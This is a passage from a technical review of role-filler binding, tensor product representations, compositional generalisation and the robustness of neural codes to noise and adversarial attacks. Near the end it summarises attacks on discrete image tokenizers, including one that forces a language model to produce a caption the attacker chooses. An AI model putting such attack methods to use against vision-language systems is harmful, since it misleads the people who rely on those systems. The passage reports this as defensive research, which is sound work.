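Park, Choi and Lee's remedy is iterative decomposition, which makes the roles and the filler compete for parts of the input. The network splits its internal representation of the input into several pieces and makes a first guess at each role and filler. An attention step divides each piece among the guesses according to how well they match, then updates each guess with a weighted average of the pieces assigned to it. The network repeats this two or three times. With this module, Fast Weight Memory was more accurate at every difficulty level. Its roles became nearly orthogonal, and its recall keys matched them.

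The competition-based method still fell short of perfect recall in the hardest version. *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2024) replaced the competition with learned dictionaries. For each role, the network forms a query from the input, finds the eight closest of 64 dictionary entries and takes a weighted average of their values. It then adds a transformed copy of the query through a bypass connection. Roles and recall keys use the same dictionary, which helps them match. Accuracy rose from 45% to 99%.

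When Park and colleagues removed the dictionary but kept the small networks around it, accuracy was still 89%, so the dictionary accounted for only about a fifth of this gain. The roles in the full version were nearly orthogonal, although nothing in the training required it. But the roles became more distinct at the same time as the keys became better matched, so it is unclear from this experiment which change improved recall. The mismatch example suggests that matching is at least as important as having distinct roles.

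#### Checking for extra parameters

Both modules add parameters, which alone might explain the better scores. One experiment tested this on bAbI stories, with people's names swapped between groups of tasks at test time. Fast Weight Memory got 2.9% of answers wrong. Adding iterative decomposition cut this to 1.2% but raised the number of parameters from 0.73 to 1.23 million. Fast Weight Memory without the module still got 2.2% wrong when enlarged to 1.89 million parameters, so the extra parameters explain only part of the gain.

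The dictionary layer reached an error of 2.0% with only 0.75 million parameters. The dictionary was essential here, since the error without it was 3.6%, higher than the original network's. The layer was also sensitive to its settings, and halving the length of the dictionary vectors raised the error to 7.2%.

Another test uses questions about coloured shapes in a picture, some about one object and others that require comparing two or three. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with the largest version of the dictionary layer.

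| Network | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear transformer | 69.3% | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| with iterative decomposition | 98.9% | 78.6% | 63.7% |
| with dictionary layer | 99.0% | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| Standard transformer | 97.4% | 84.3% | 62.7% |

Extra parameters do not explain these gains either, because linear transformers with almost four times as many parameters did worse than the small one. The number of attention heads, which retrieve information in parallel, matters more. With eight small heads instead of four larger ones, the plain linear transformer scored 78.3% on two-object questions, and adding iterative decomposition changed this to 78.0%. Much of the modules' benefit here comes from compensating for the weaknesses of linear attention. A standard transformer, with no explicit roles, did better than either module on two-object questions.

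### Fixed roles and operations on whole trees

*Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Differentiable Tree Machine, which does not need to find roles because its input is already a tree and every position in the tree has a role vector that training never changes. These vectors all have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal. The machine's three operations on whole trees are taking the left branch, taking the right branch and joining two trees under a new root. Each is a fixed matrix, as in Smolensky's original theory.

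Take "birds know cats chase dogs", with each verb above its subject and object. *Know* is at the root, *birds* is on its left and *chase* is on its right. Below *chase* are *cats* on the left and *dogs* on the right. A tree with three levels has seven positions, so the roles need seven numbers. The simplest choice gives each position its own column, in the order root, left, right, left-left, left-right, right-left, right-right. If *know* is (0, 4), *birds* is (2, 2), *chase* is (5, 0), and *cats* and *dogs* are as before, the tree is:

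[[0, 2, 5, 0, 0, 1, 3], [4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, −1]]

Taking the right branch should move *chase* to the root, *cats* to the left and *dogs* to the right, and delete everything else. The matrix that does this is a sum of three outer products, each pairing a new position with an old one:

D = root ⊗ right + left ⊗ right-left + right ⊗ right-right

Multiplying D by a role takes the dot product of that role with the second vector in each pair. For the role of *cats*, right-left, the three dot products are 0, 1 and 0, so the result is the left role. For the role of *know*, all three are 0, so *know* disappears. Applying D to every role in the tree gives chase ⊗ root + cats ⊗ left + dogs ⊗ right, or:

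[[5, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0], [0, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0]]

D changes only the roles, so it moves an unfamiliar word as accurately as a familiar one. Joining reverses the process by moving a one-word tree for "birds" to the left, moving the tree for "cats chase dogs" down to the right, and adding know ⊗ root.

Orthogonality keeps the formula for D simple. If the left and right roles had a dot product of 0.1, D would also add a tenth of *birds* to *chase* at the root, and the error would carry through further operations. Replacing the second vector in each pair with the exact unbinding vector for that position would remove the error, so the roles only need to be linearly independent, as with storage.

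At each step, a small transformer assigns weights to the three operations and to the trees in memory, and the machine stores the resulting blend as a new tree. Blending lets gradient descent adjust the choices, and by the end of training the weights have settled on one operation and one tree at a time. When Soulos and colleagues forced the machine to make all-or-nothing choices during training, it learned almost nothing.

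The machine learned to insert words such as "was" and "by", which none of the three operations does directly. It took the missing branch of a tree with only one child, which gave an empty tree, and then joined two empty trees under the new word.

#### What the operations contribute

The main tests require networks to convert between English sentences and logical forms after training on 10,000 examples. One test uses adjectives that never occurred in training. Another uses sentences with three or four adjectives, where training sentences had at most two, so the extra adjectives can fill positions that were always empty in training. The Differentiable Tree Machine scored 100% on both tests in three of the four tasks. The four standard networks scored 0% with new adjectives and at most 19% with longer sentences. The machine's averages exclude runs that did not reach 90% accuracy in training.

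Access to parse trees cannot explain the difference, because two of the four competitors also work on trees. The role vectors are not enough to explain it either. Soulos and colleagues trained a version that kept the fixed, orthogonal roles but learned the three operation matrices, and it scored 99% with new adjectives but only 35% on longer sentences.

The theory of transfer explains the drop. A role that was always empty in training is orthogonal to every role that was filled, so the weights that should move its filler get no useful training signal. Orthogonal roles therefore prevent a network with learned operations from generalising to new positions. The predefined matrices work there because their designers specified how to treat every position. The score may have stayed above zero because some longer sentences divide their adjectives between two noun phrases and so may not fill any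 new position.

### A sparse version, with and without parses

The original machine needs a role for every position a tree might have, and with deep trees even a single example would not fit in memory. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) solved this by listing only the filled positions, each with its word vector and a whole number as its address. The root is 1, its left and right children are 2 and 3, and the two children of the right branch are 5 and 7. To take the right branch, the model keeps the odd addresses except 1 and drops the last binary digit of each, so 3, 5 and 7 become 1, 2 and 3.

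This is still a tensor product representation, in which each role is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Together with a new way of summarising trees for the transformer and a limit on the number of nodes, it cut memory use on the sentence task from 12.3 to 1.8 gigabytes. Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that it gives up similarity between roles, which could support generalisation across positions and was one of the original attractions of tensor products. The machine nevertheless kept its perfect scores on the sentence task before they imposed the node limit, so its generalisation there cannot come from similarity between roles.

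The new version also accepts plain sequences. One of its tests was SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The machine builds its output as a tree, using either a parse from a hand-written program or a uniform layout that contains no information about the structure. The table gives the best accuracy in five runs, and its last column gives the average for the parsed version.

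| What is new in the test | Standard transformer | Tree machine, uniform layout | Tree machine, parsed output | Parsed output, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word absent from training | 0% | 98% | 99% | 80% |
| Longer sequences | 7% | 6% | 75% | 34% |
| A withheld pattern of words | 100% | 98% | 95% | 19% |
| Very different combinations of known words | 2% | 0% | 3% | 2% |

Nearly all of the machine's advantage on longer sequences comes from the parse. It handles new words without the parse, which fits the idea that operations on roles can move any filler. But it fails on very different combinations of known words, although new combinations are usually the mildest kind of novelty. Its tree operations would work on those commands too, but the ordinary transformer that selects the operations has difficulty choosing the right ones.

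The gaps between the best and average scores are large because some runs never learned the training set. Soulos and colleagues compare every network by its best run, but a user who trained the machine once could easily get a much worse result.

Several features besides the roles were also necessary. The original Differentiable Tree Machine, adapted to sequences, scored zero on every SCAN test, including the one with familiar examples. It also had orthogonal roles, but it summarised each tree with a fixed weighted sum, whereas the new version uses attention. When a word had appeared in only one training example, the new version scored 87% with random noise in the word vectors and zero without it. To handle entirely new words, it also needed random word vectors that stayed fixed during training, probably because training would otherwise have given the vectors of familiar words a pattern that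 a new word's vector would lack.

### Recombining the properties of objects

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) applies fixed roles to objects instead of sentences. Shape, colour, size, position and orientation each have a role vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The network receives two objects and the name of a property, and must return the first object with that property taken from the second. For example, given a red circle, a green square and "shape", it should return a red square.

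In one test, the training data included red objects and squares but no red squares, so the test combined familiar bindings in a new way. On this and two similar tests, a single layer of the new attention mechanism had a lower error than a single layer of ordinary attention or of a residual network, another standard design. The new mechanism kept its advantage when Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz added a component that mixed shape with colour, so that changing one property also affected another part of the object. All three networks started from a copy of the first object, which removes one possible source of unfairness in the comparison.

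With these roles, the basic task amounts to replacing one column of a matrix with the same column of another. The new mechanism can read a column by its role, subtract it and write another in its place, so most of the solution is already built in. The experiment shows that building in suitable operations helps a network learn such a task, but not how the network would find the properties in an image, since Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz supplied them by hand. They also warn that the advantage may not hold in networks with several layers.

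None of these experiments tested orthogonality directly by training the same network several times and varying only the overlap between its roles. The closest is the version of the Differentiable Tree Machine with learned operations, which had perfectly orthogonal roles but still failed on most longer sentences. The memory networks give weaker evidence in favour of orthogonality, because their roles became more distinct as their recall improved.

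### Small tasks and large models

One objection to this line of work is that its successes come from small synthetic tasks and that its networks have not displaced standard transformers. Results on natural text support this objection. In GeoQuery, a network must translate ordinary English questions about geography into database queries. The sparse tree machine scored 73% on familiar kinds of question, while a standard transformer scored 88%. On questions whose templates were withheld from training, the sparse tree machine scored 20% and the transformer 79%.

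On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, iterative decomposition reduced a linear transformer's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, from 37.5 to 37.2, and the dictionary layer reduced it to 37.0. Switching to the corrective memory update reduced it to 36.7 without either module, so on real text, changing how the network updates its memory helped more than improving how it separates its input into roles and fillers.

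Soulos and colleagues reply that GeoQuery has only about 500 training examples, too few for their machine to find the underlying structure in such varied language. They train every network from scratch to compare architectures without the effects of pretraining on huge amounts of text, and they note that even pretrained models have performed poorly on examples unlike their training data. They also cite the savings in memory and parameters as evidence that the approach can scale. These are reasonable arguments for continuing the research, but they have not trained a large model with built-in tree operations, which would be much stronger evidence.

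Tensor products have had more success as additions to standard designs. Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues built the TP-Transformer for mathematics problems in 2019, and Jiang and colleagues built a version for summarising text in 2021. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) cites both as cases where tensor product ideas improved transformers. Large language models with linear attention also use the outer-product memory, but they learn their own keys and have neither fixed roles nor predefined operations on trees.

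## Experiments with ordinary networks trained from scratch

An ordinary network has no predefined roles and no binding operation, so it can handle new arrangements only if it learns how during training. An experimenter who trains such a network from scratch decides exactly which arrangements are in its training data. Networks failed in the best-known early experiments, but more recent experiments have produced successes, mostly by making the training examples more varied.

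### Known words in new places

In 2020 Kim and Linzen published COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. One training sentence is "A hedgehog ate the cake", and *hedgehog* occurs in training only as a subject. The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where the network must bind *hedgehog* to the object role. Standard networks got 96–99% of familiar kinds of sentence right but only 16–35% of the new kinds.

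COGS also trains networks on phrases nested two deep, such as "the cake on the table in a house", and tests them on phrases nested three or four deep. *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2021) attributes such failures to entanglement in standard networks, where changing one factor, such as a word's meaning, also changes how the network represents others, such as the word's relation to the verb. The low scores also depended heavily on the set-up. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised a transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81% through changes such as how it encodes word positions and when training stops.

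A second line of experiments used stories. In *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019) trained two networks to answer questions about events such as a visit to a restaurant. The older network, the Story Gestalt model, used a purely conjunctive code, with a separate input unit for each filler-role pair, such as Albert-as-agent. The newer one, a translation network with attention, had one fixed vector for each word, and people's names had similar vectors.

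Some characters were agents in other training stories but never appeared in restaurant stories. When one of them, Lois, visited a restaurant in the test, the Story Gestalt model usually replaced her with a character who had often been there, while the attention network answered correctly. This fits the idea that overlap between similar fillers helps, but the two networks differed in many other ways.

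Both networks did badly when a story broke a rule that had always held in training. For example, expensive restaurants had always been far away, and when a story said that one was near, the networks tended to answer that it was far. Shuffling the sentences of a story also made both perform worse, the attention network more so. Puebla and colleagues conclude that neither network binds independent roles and fillers. The failures on broken rules are weak evidence for this, because a network could store the right binding and still infer the distance from the price, which training had never penalised.

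Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, followed up with stories set in a coffee shop. They gave each word a random vector of 50 numbers, so most pairs of vectors were nearly orthogonal and carried no information about the words' meanings. When each role had only six possible fillers in training, all four networks scored 0% on stories with unfamiliar fillers, always answering with a filler from the training set.

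Chen and colleagues then drew a new random vector for every filler in every story. Two networks with an external memory learned to answer questions about all the roles. A basic recurrent network learned none of them. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, learned only the role that always came at the same point in the story. Both networks with external memory also scored 100% on a test of new bindings, in which each of 1,000 fillers appeared only in the one role, out of four, that it had never filled in training. Every network still failed on shuffled stories.

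One of the successful networks keeps a matrix of rapidly changing connection strengths, much like the associative memories described earlier. The other, a simplified Neural Turing Machine, has 128 memory slots. It learned to write each role's fillers to particular slots and to read from those slots when asked about that role. Separate slots amount to orthogonal roles, so the network learned to use something close to them. However, the slots were part of its design, and Chen and colleagues did not test a version with overlapping slots.

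Standard transformers can also learn to bind variables without a dedicated memory. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one on 450,000 short programs. To find the value of *w*, it might have to follow the chain w = j, j = k, k = 2 among many irrelevant lines. Accuracy stayed near 12% at first, then jumped to 56% when the network learned to guess numbers from the first two lines. It later jumped again and ended above 99.9% on programs outside the training set. The same generator produced the training and test programs, using 26 variables and ten digits. Training almost certainly included all 260 variable-digit pairs many times, so the test required only new combinations of familiar pairs.

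### Separate codes that do not recombine

Many researchers hoped that networks would generalise if they learned *disentangled* representations, which encode each property of an image, such as shape or position, in its own component. Such a representation is close to a tensor product with one orthogonal role for each property. If orthogonal roles were enough for generalisation, disentangled networks should generalise easily to new combinations of properties.

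Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The images showed simple shapes that varied in five properties. When training left out one of the 243 combinations formed by dividing each property's values into three groups, every network could still rebuild images from that combination. But when training left out all squares in the right half of the image, every network failed to rebuild them, although training had included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The degree of disentanglement affected the kind of error but not whether the networks succeeded. Entangled networks tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while disentangled ones produced the most similar shape that training had included there.

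Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the image, and gave the decoder the correct value of each property directly, but it still could not draw the missing squares. A later study, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), found that encoders fail too. The networks in that study had almost perfectly disentangled codes for familiar images, but the encoder gave a square on the right a code that overlapped with those of other shapes. A code that looks disentangled on the training images may therefore not be disentangled on new ones.

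In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained decoder networks to draw a blurred dot at a given position. The networks received the horizontal and vertical coordinates through separate units. Training omitted all dots in the centre of the image. Given coordinates in that region, the networks drew several dots at once, a mixture of training images that shared one coordinate with the requested dot. Later layers had mixed the two coordinates, even though they were completely separate in the input.

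The correct image in this task is an outer product. In a 3 × 3 image, the outer product of the profile (0, 1, 0) with itself has a single 1 in the centre and 0s elsewhere. Adding a vertical stripe to a horizontal one instead gives a cross, with a 2 in the centre and 1s along the arms. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel theory predicts a sum of this kind, f₁(x) + f₂(y), for new pairs, and the networks' mixtures had roughly that form.

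Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One was to make the network turn each coordinate into its own image-sized array, with a penalty that kept these arrays simple. The other was to add training images of single stripes, each showing only one coordinate. A network trained only on stripes drew crosses at new points, but adding a few dots to the training set made it draw dots instead. The number of images needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to the image width when stripes were included, compared with the cube of the width for dots alone.

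Both remedies worked on a toy problem, and Liang and colleagues do not claim they will work everywhere. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz still describe the link between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear, and they identify interacting properties as the hard case.

### More variety or more data

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the share of possible combinations that appeared in the training set. They trained a standard image network to predict two properties of a single object, such as its colour and shape, and tested it on pairs of values that had never appeared together in training.

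More images of the same combinations helped little. With three values per property and each value paired with only one partner in training, up to four times as many images still left drops in accuracy of 60–80% on unseen combinations. More combinations helped much more, and they also changed the network's internal code:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a readout trained on all combinations | Internal code | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations |
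|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Properties mixed together | Chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | Sums and near-orthogonality begin to appear | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | Sums explain over 80% of the variance; average cosine between properties below 0.2 | Above 90% on most image sets |

In the middle range, a linear readout can recover both properties perfectly from the network's code, but the network itself still gets many new combinations wrong. Its own classifier was trained only on the familiar ones.

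Near-orthogonality and generalisation rose together, as one would expect from the orthogonality theorem. However, the experiment varied coverage, and greater coverage could have improved each separately. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose the best point in each training run.

They also proved that two partners for each value can be enough if the code is already a sum of one vector per property. For example, the vector for a blue square equals blue circle − red circle + red square. The proof requires the vectors for different values to be close to linearly independent, but not necessarily orthogonal.

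### Binding two objects in one vector

When an input contains two objects, a network also has to record which properties belong to the same object. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) tests whether ordinary transformers can learn to do this for objects they have never seen.

They trained two transformers together, a scene encoder and a query encoder. The scene encoder turns a scene of one or two objects into a vector of 512 numbers. The query encoder does the same for a query, which is either a single property, such as red, or a whole object, such as a red square. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is the score for how well the query matches the scene. CLIP has the same design, with images and captions in place of scenes and queries. Neither encoder receives the other's input, so the scene vector has to contain the bindings before it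 is compared with a query.

Uselis and colleagues divided all possible objects into two sets, one for training scenes and one for test scenes. If red squares were reserved for testing, the network was trained on other red objects and other squares but never on a red square. To pass the test, it had to score the objects in a scene higher than objects made by swapping their properties. For a scene with a red square and a blue circle, the wrong answers would be a red circle and a blue square.

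The networks learned to recognise individual properties in new objects early. Recognising whole objects required much wider coverage:

| Possible objects | Coverage needed | Number of training objects |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | About 50% | About 200 |
| 2,500 | About 30% | About 750 |
| 125,000 | Between 30% and 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

In the largest case, accuracy went from below chance at 30% coverage to nearly perfect at 40%. The larger collections require a smaller share of the objects but a greater number of them. With 400 objects, made from 20 colours and 20 shapes, each colour occurs with about ten shapes at half coverage. With 2,500 objects, each colour occurs with about 15.

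Two features of the training made the task easier. The scenes were sequences of symbols with markers showing where each object began and ended, so the network did not have to work out which symbols formed an object. Training also included wrong queries made by swapping properties between objects, which directly penalised binding errors. Uselis and colleagues repeated the experiment on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, and their main findings held even when the squares overlapped and the pictures were noisy.

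### Sums and products

Uselis and colleagues next looked for a simple formula that would predict the scene vectors from the properties. Suppose the first object has colour c₁ and shape s₁, and the second has colour c₂ and shape s₂. They compared three formulas, in which ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number:

- *Additive*: u(c₁) + u(s₁) + u(c₂) + u(s₂)
- *Product for each object*: the additive formula + v₁(c₁) ⊙ v₁(s₁) + v₂(c₂) ⊙ v₂(s₂)
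- *Global product*: the additive formula + v₁(c₁) ⊙ v₁(s₁) ⊙ v₂(c₂) ⊙ v₂(s₂)

The u vectors are the same for both objects, while the v vectors depend on whether an object comes first or second. Training finds the vectors that best fit some of the scenes, and each formula is then tested on scenes made of held-out objects. All three formulas preserved the individual properties. The two with products also preserved the objects, but the additive one did not. The global product did best, especially with larger collections of objects.

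The additive formula must fail because of the superposition catastrophe. Using different vectors for the first and second objects would separate "red square, blue circle" from "red circle, blue square", but a linear readout still could not detect whether a scene has a red square in either position. Each scene can be given in two orders, and the two versions with a red square use, between them, the same eight property vectors as the two versions without one. The readout's scores for each pair therefore have the same total, so it cannot score both versions with a red square higher than both versions without one.

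Any network of this design that recognises objects must therefore do more than add. A conjunctive code would also meet this requirement, but a formula fitted to some of its objects could not predict the rest. The product formulas successfully predicted held-out objects, which indicates that the networks had learned a reusable rule.

As in Gayler's scheme, v₁(c₁) ⊙ v₁(s₁) is a compressed tensor product, here of a colour and a shape. It joins the two fillers directly instead of joining each to a separate role vector, much as chase ⊗ cats ⊗ dogs joins the parts of a fact. The second formula adds up one such binding for each object, as Smolensky's scheme would. The global product is less like his scheme because it multiplies both objects together, so the effect of replacing one object depends on the other. Since the global product fitted best, the networks may not store a scene as a sum of separately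 bound objects.

With compression, orthogonal roles also no longer guarantee orthogonal bindings. The roles (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but multiplying each by the filler (1, 2), element by element, gives (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a dot product of −3. Outer products of the same roles and filler would be orthogonal.

To see how general the pattern was, Uselis and colleagues trained about 500 networks with different settings and fitted the global product to each, using half of the possible objects. The fit was better for networks that recognised more held-out objects. This correlation was strong, though slightly weaker with 125,000 objects.

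The correlation does not show that orthogonal roles cause generalisation, because the formula does not require orthogonal vectors and Uselis and colleagues did not vary how much the vectors overlapped. It also does not fully establish that multiplication is the cause. The formula can preserve the identity of held-out objects only if the network's vectors contain that information, so some correlation would be expected even if multiplication were not the cause.

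### Why CLIP resists a simple formula

CLIP often fails to match an image to the caption that pairs colours and shapes correctly. But earlier work had found that a readout trained on its image vectors alone, or on its caption vectors alone, can recover the pairings. Uselis and colleagues asked why this information, which both encoders contain, does not help CLIP match images to captions.

Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of one vector for each object. These sums explained about 90% of the variance for captions and 75–84% for images of pairs of coloured animals. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's usually produced a vector close to that of the intended new scene. On one set of rendered shapes, this worked every time when the two objects had no property in common, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour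 or shape. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the failures come from interference, because objects that share a property have overlapping vectors.

Uselis and colleagues also estimated a vector for each property. When they subtracted these vectors from CLIP's caption vectors, a readout identified the individual properties only 6% of the time but still identified the objects 99% of the time. Subtracting the object vectors removed both kinds of information. The binding information is therefore in the part of each object vector that is not the sum of its property vectors.

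They found no simple rule that this extra part followed. They trained small networks, with up to 4,096 hidden units, to predict CLIP's scene vectors from the properties of the objects. For scenes made of held-out objects, the predictions usually preserved the individual properties but preserved the objects at most about 20% of the time. Two methods based on decision trees did no better, and the global product scored near zero. But even small predictors worked well for the networks trained from scratch that generalised.

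Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's mapping from properties to objects is complex and largely specific to each combination, which makes it close to a conjunctive code. If the image and caption encoders each learn arbitrary vectors for familiar objects, they share no rule that would produce matching vectors for a new one. This would explain why each encoder can bind properties on its own but the two fail when used together.

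The comparison with the networks trained from scratch is uneven because the rendered shapes came in only 24 combinations of colour and shape, and the animals in 96, whereas the experiments above used 400 to 125,000. A predictor has less chance of discovering a rule from so few objects. A rule may also exist that none of these predictors could learn. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of complexity depends on the predictors they chose.

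It is also unclear why CLIP learned such a mapping. Sparse coverage is a plausible cause, since Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found that many adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. But the scenes used to train the networks from scratch were also much simpler, and their training included queries with exchanged properties. Training a CLIP-like model on photographs while changing only the coverage would separate these explanations, but Uselis and colleagues know of no real-world collection with all the combinations this test would need.

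## Resistance to noise and adversarial inputs

A network that generalises well may still fail when noise or an attacker alters its input slightly. Orthogonal codes limit how far random noise in one stored item spreads to the others. Discrete codes remove small errors by replacing each vector with the nearest entry on a fixed list. Non-overlapping features may also make a network harder to fool with *adversarial* inputs, which somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to produce a wrong answer. A code that protects against one kind of disturbance may not protect against another, though papers often conflate these claims.

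### Random noise

In the earlier worked example, roles with a dot product of 0.6 amplified random noise by 25% during exact unbinding. Random noise still does little harm in a space of many dimensions because, like a random role, it overlaps very little with any given direction. In 1,000 dimensions, a random disturbance of length ε typically changes the result of a readout vector of length 1 by about 3% of ε. An attacker who knows the readout vector can align the disturbance with it and change the result by ε, about 32 times as much. Orthogonal codes do not change this ratio, which depends only on the number of dimensions.

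A network can withstand random noise but fail under a small adversarial attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report that random noise left 98% of a CLIP image encoder's answers correct on images where a small attack had fooled it every time.

They also trained classifiers to sort small photographs into ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the output. Each class has its own direction in this layer, so the directions overlap more when the layer has fewer dimensions. They tested the classifiers on clean images, images corrupted by effects such as blur, noise or weather, and images attacked by changing each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255.

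| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap (absolute cosine) | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The classifiers kept 85–87% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images at every width, so reducing the overlap did not make them more resistant to corruption. This does not refute the algebra, because the algebra concerns noise added to the stored vector, while this corruption was added to the pixels and passed through twelve layers before it reached the class directions.

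*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) links robustness to features with a single meaning, but the noise in its example was in 90% of the training labels. The most accurate class relied on a dimension that responded to one kind of object, and the least accurate class on a dimension that responded to several. This comparison is only suggestive, and it concerns features, not roles.

### Snapping to the nearest entry

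Suppose a codebook has two entries, *cats* at (1, 2) and *dogs* at (3, −1), which are 3.6 apart. Any noisy version of *cats* within 1.8 of the original is still nearer to *cats* than to *dogs*, so replacing it with the nearest entry removes the error completely. Clean-up does this after unbinding. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) applies the same step to messages between the parts of a network. It cuts each message vector into G segments and replaces each with the nearest of L entries in a shared codebook, which allows Lᴳ different messages.

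Liu and colleagues proved upper bounds on how far an average over n training examples can differ from the true average. Without a codebook, the bound grows with the number of dimensions in the message and includes a term for how sharply the output responds to small changes. With a codebook of L entries and a message of G segments, that term disappears and G ln L replaces the number of dimensions. For 15 segments and 30 entries, G ln L is about 51, whereas their example of a continuous message has around 100,000 dimensions. But a lower upper bound does not guarantee better performance. The theorems also assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training set, while most of the experiments deliberately changed the distribution.

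In one experiment, discrete messages raised a transformer's accuracy on questions about coloured shapes from 76% to 88% when the questions involved two objects and from 57% to 63% when they involved three. Graph networks trained to predict the movements of five objects also generalised better to two or three when the messages they passed between objects were discrete. Average scores rose on all eight Atari games tested. Liu and colleagues count six of these gains as statistically significant, although only five have p-values below 0.05. These results mostly concern generalisation. The closest test of noise resistance was a small simulation, in which a codebook made an attention layer less sensitive to unfamiliar random distractors.

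Other work uses codebooks more directly against noise. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) reports gains on seven sets of unusual images after adding a discrete token to each image patch's ordinary embedding. The speech recogniser in *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR* (2025) treats codebook entries as clean speech and what is lost in rounding to them as noise.

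The largest gains in robustness to attack are in classifying radio signals. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) trained a network to recognise six types of signal from 64 symbols, each chosen from a codebook of 128 entries. Under a multi-step attack of strength 0.1, it kept about 90% accuracy, while a similar network without a codebook fell to about 33%. On clean signals, the codebook lowered accuracy only slightly, from 100% to 99.47%.

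Another defence cleans the signal before classification by compressing and rebuilding it. With a discrete codebook, accuracy stayed above 95% under small and medium attacks. With a continuous version of the same cleaner, accuracy fell to 54% at attack strength 0.1. Both cleaners compress the signal, so this comparison is better evidence that discreteness itself helps.

### When the attacker allows for the codebook

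Rounding to a codebook can make a network look safer than it is. Most attacks follow the gradient, repeatedly changing the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The rounded output stays constant and then jumps, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient. An attacker can get round this by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were smooth. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine recent defences depended on gradients that were unhelpful in some way. One of the seven, which rounded each pixel value to one of a fixed set of levels, had 0% accuracy against their attack when used on its own.

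*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and tests on small photographs. Such a defence cannot just round pixel values more coarsely, because it would lose too much accuracy on clean images.

This history makes the radio results harder to interpret. The attack on the cleaned signals targeted the classifier without accounting for the cleaner. The classifier with a built-in codebook chooses its entries partly at random, which can also weaken an attack unless the attacker averages over many draws. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic report only two gradient attacks, so a better-adapted attack might do more damage.

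Stronger attacks have defeated image codebooks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) tested tokenizers, networks that turn a picture into a sequence of codebook entries for larger models to use. With one called UniTok, accuracy on an easy ten-class set of photographs fell from 99.2% to 0% under an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. Another attack made a language model give a caption of the attacker's choosing by matching the picture's entries to those of a different picture. It did not need access to the language model.

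Bhagwatkar and colleagues then retrained only the encoder, which produces the vectors that the codebook rounds, to give attacked images nearly the same vectors as the originals. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 92.1%, with no loss on clean images from that set. The codebook did not change, so the improvement could not have come from it. Rounding removes an error only if the encoder keeps that error small. Training against stronger attacks reduced accuracy on clean images, in the most extreme case from 67.3% to 42.3% on the much harder ImageNet set.

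### What a codebook costs

Near the boundary between two entries, rounding makes a small error larger. Suppose an encoder produces (1.9, 0.6), which is slightly nearer to *cats* than to *dogs*. A disturbance of (0.2, −0.2), of length 0.28, moves it to (2.1, 0.4), which is nearer to *dogs*. Rounding then changes the output from *cats* to *dogs*, a distance of 3.6. Without the codebook, later layers would have received a vector that was wrong by only 0.28 and still showed that the input was ambiguous.

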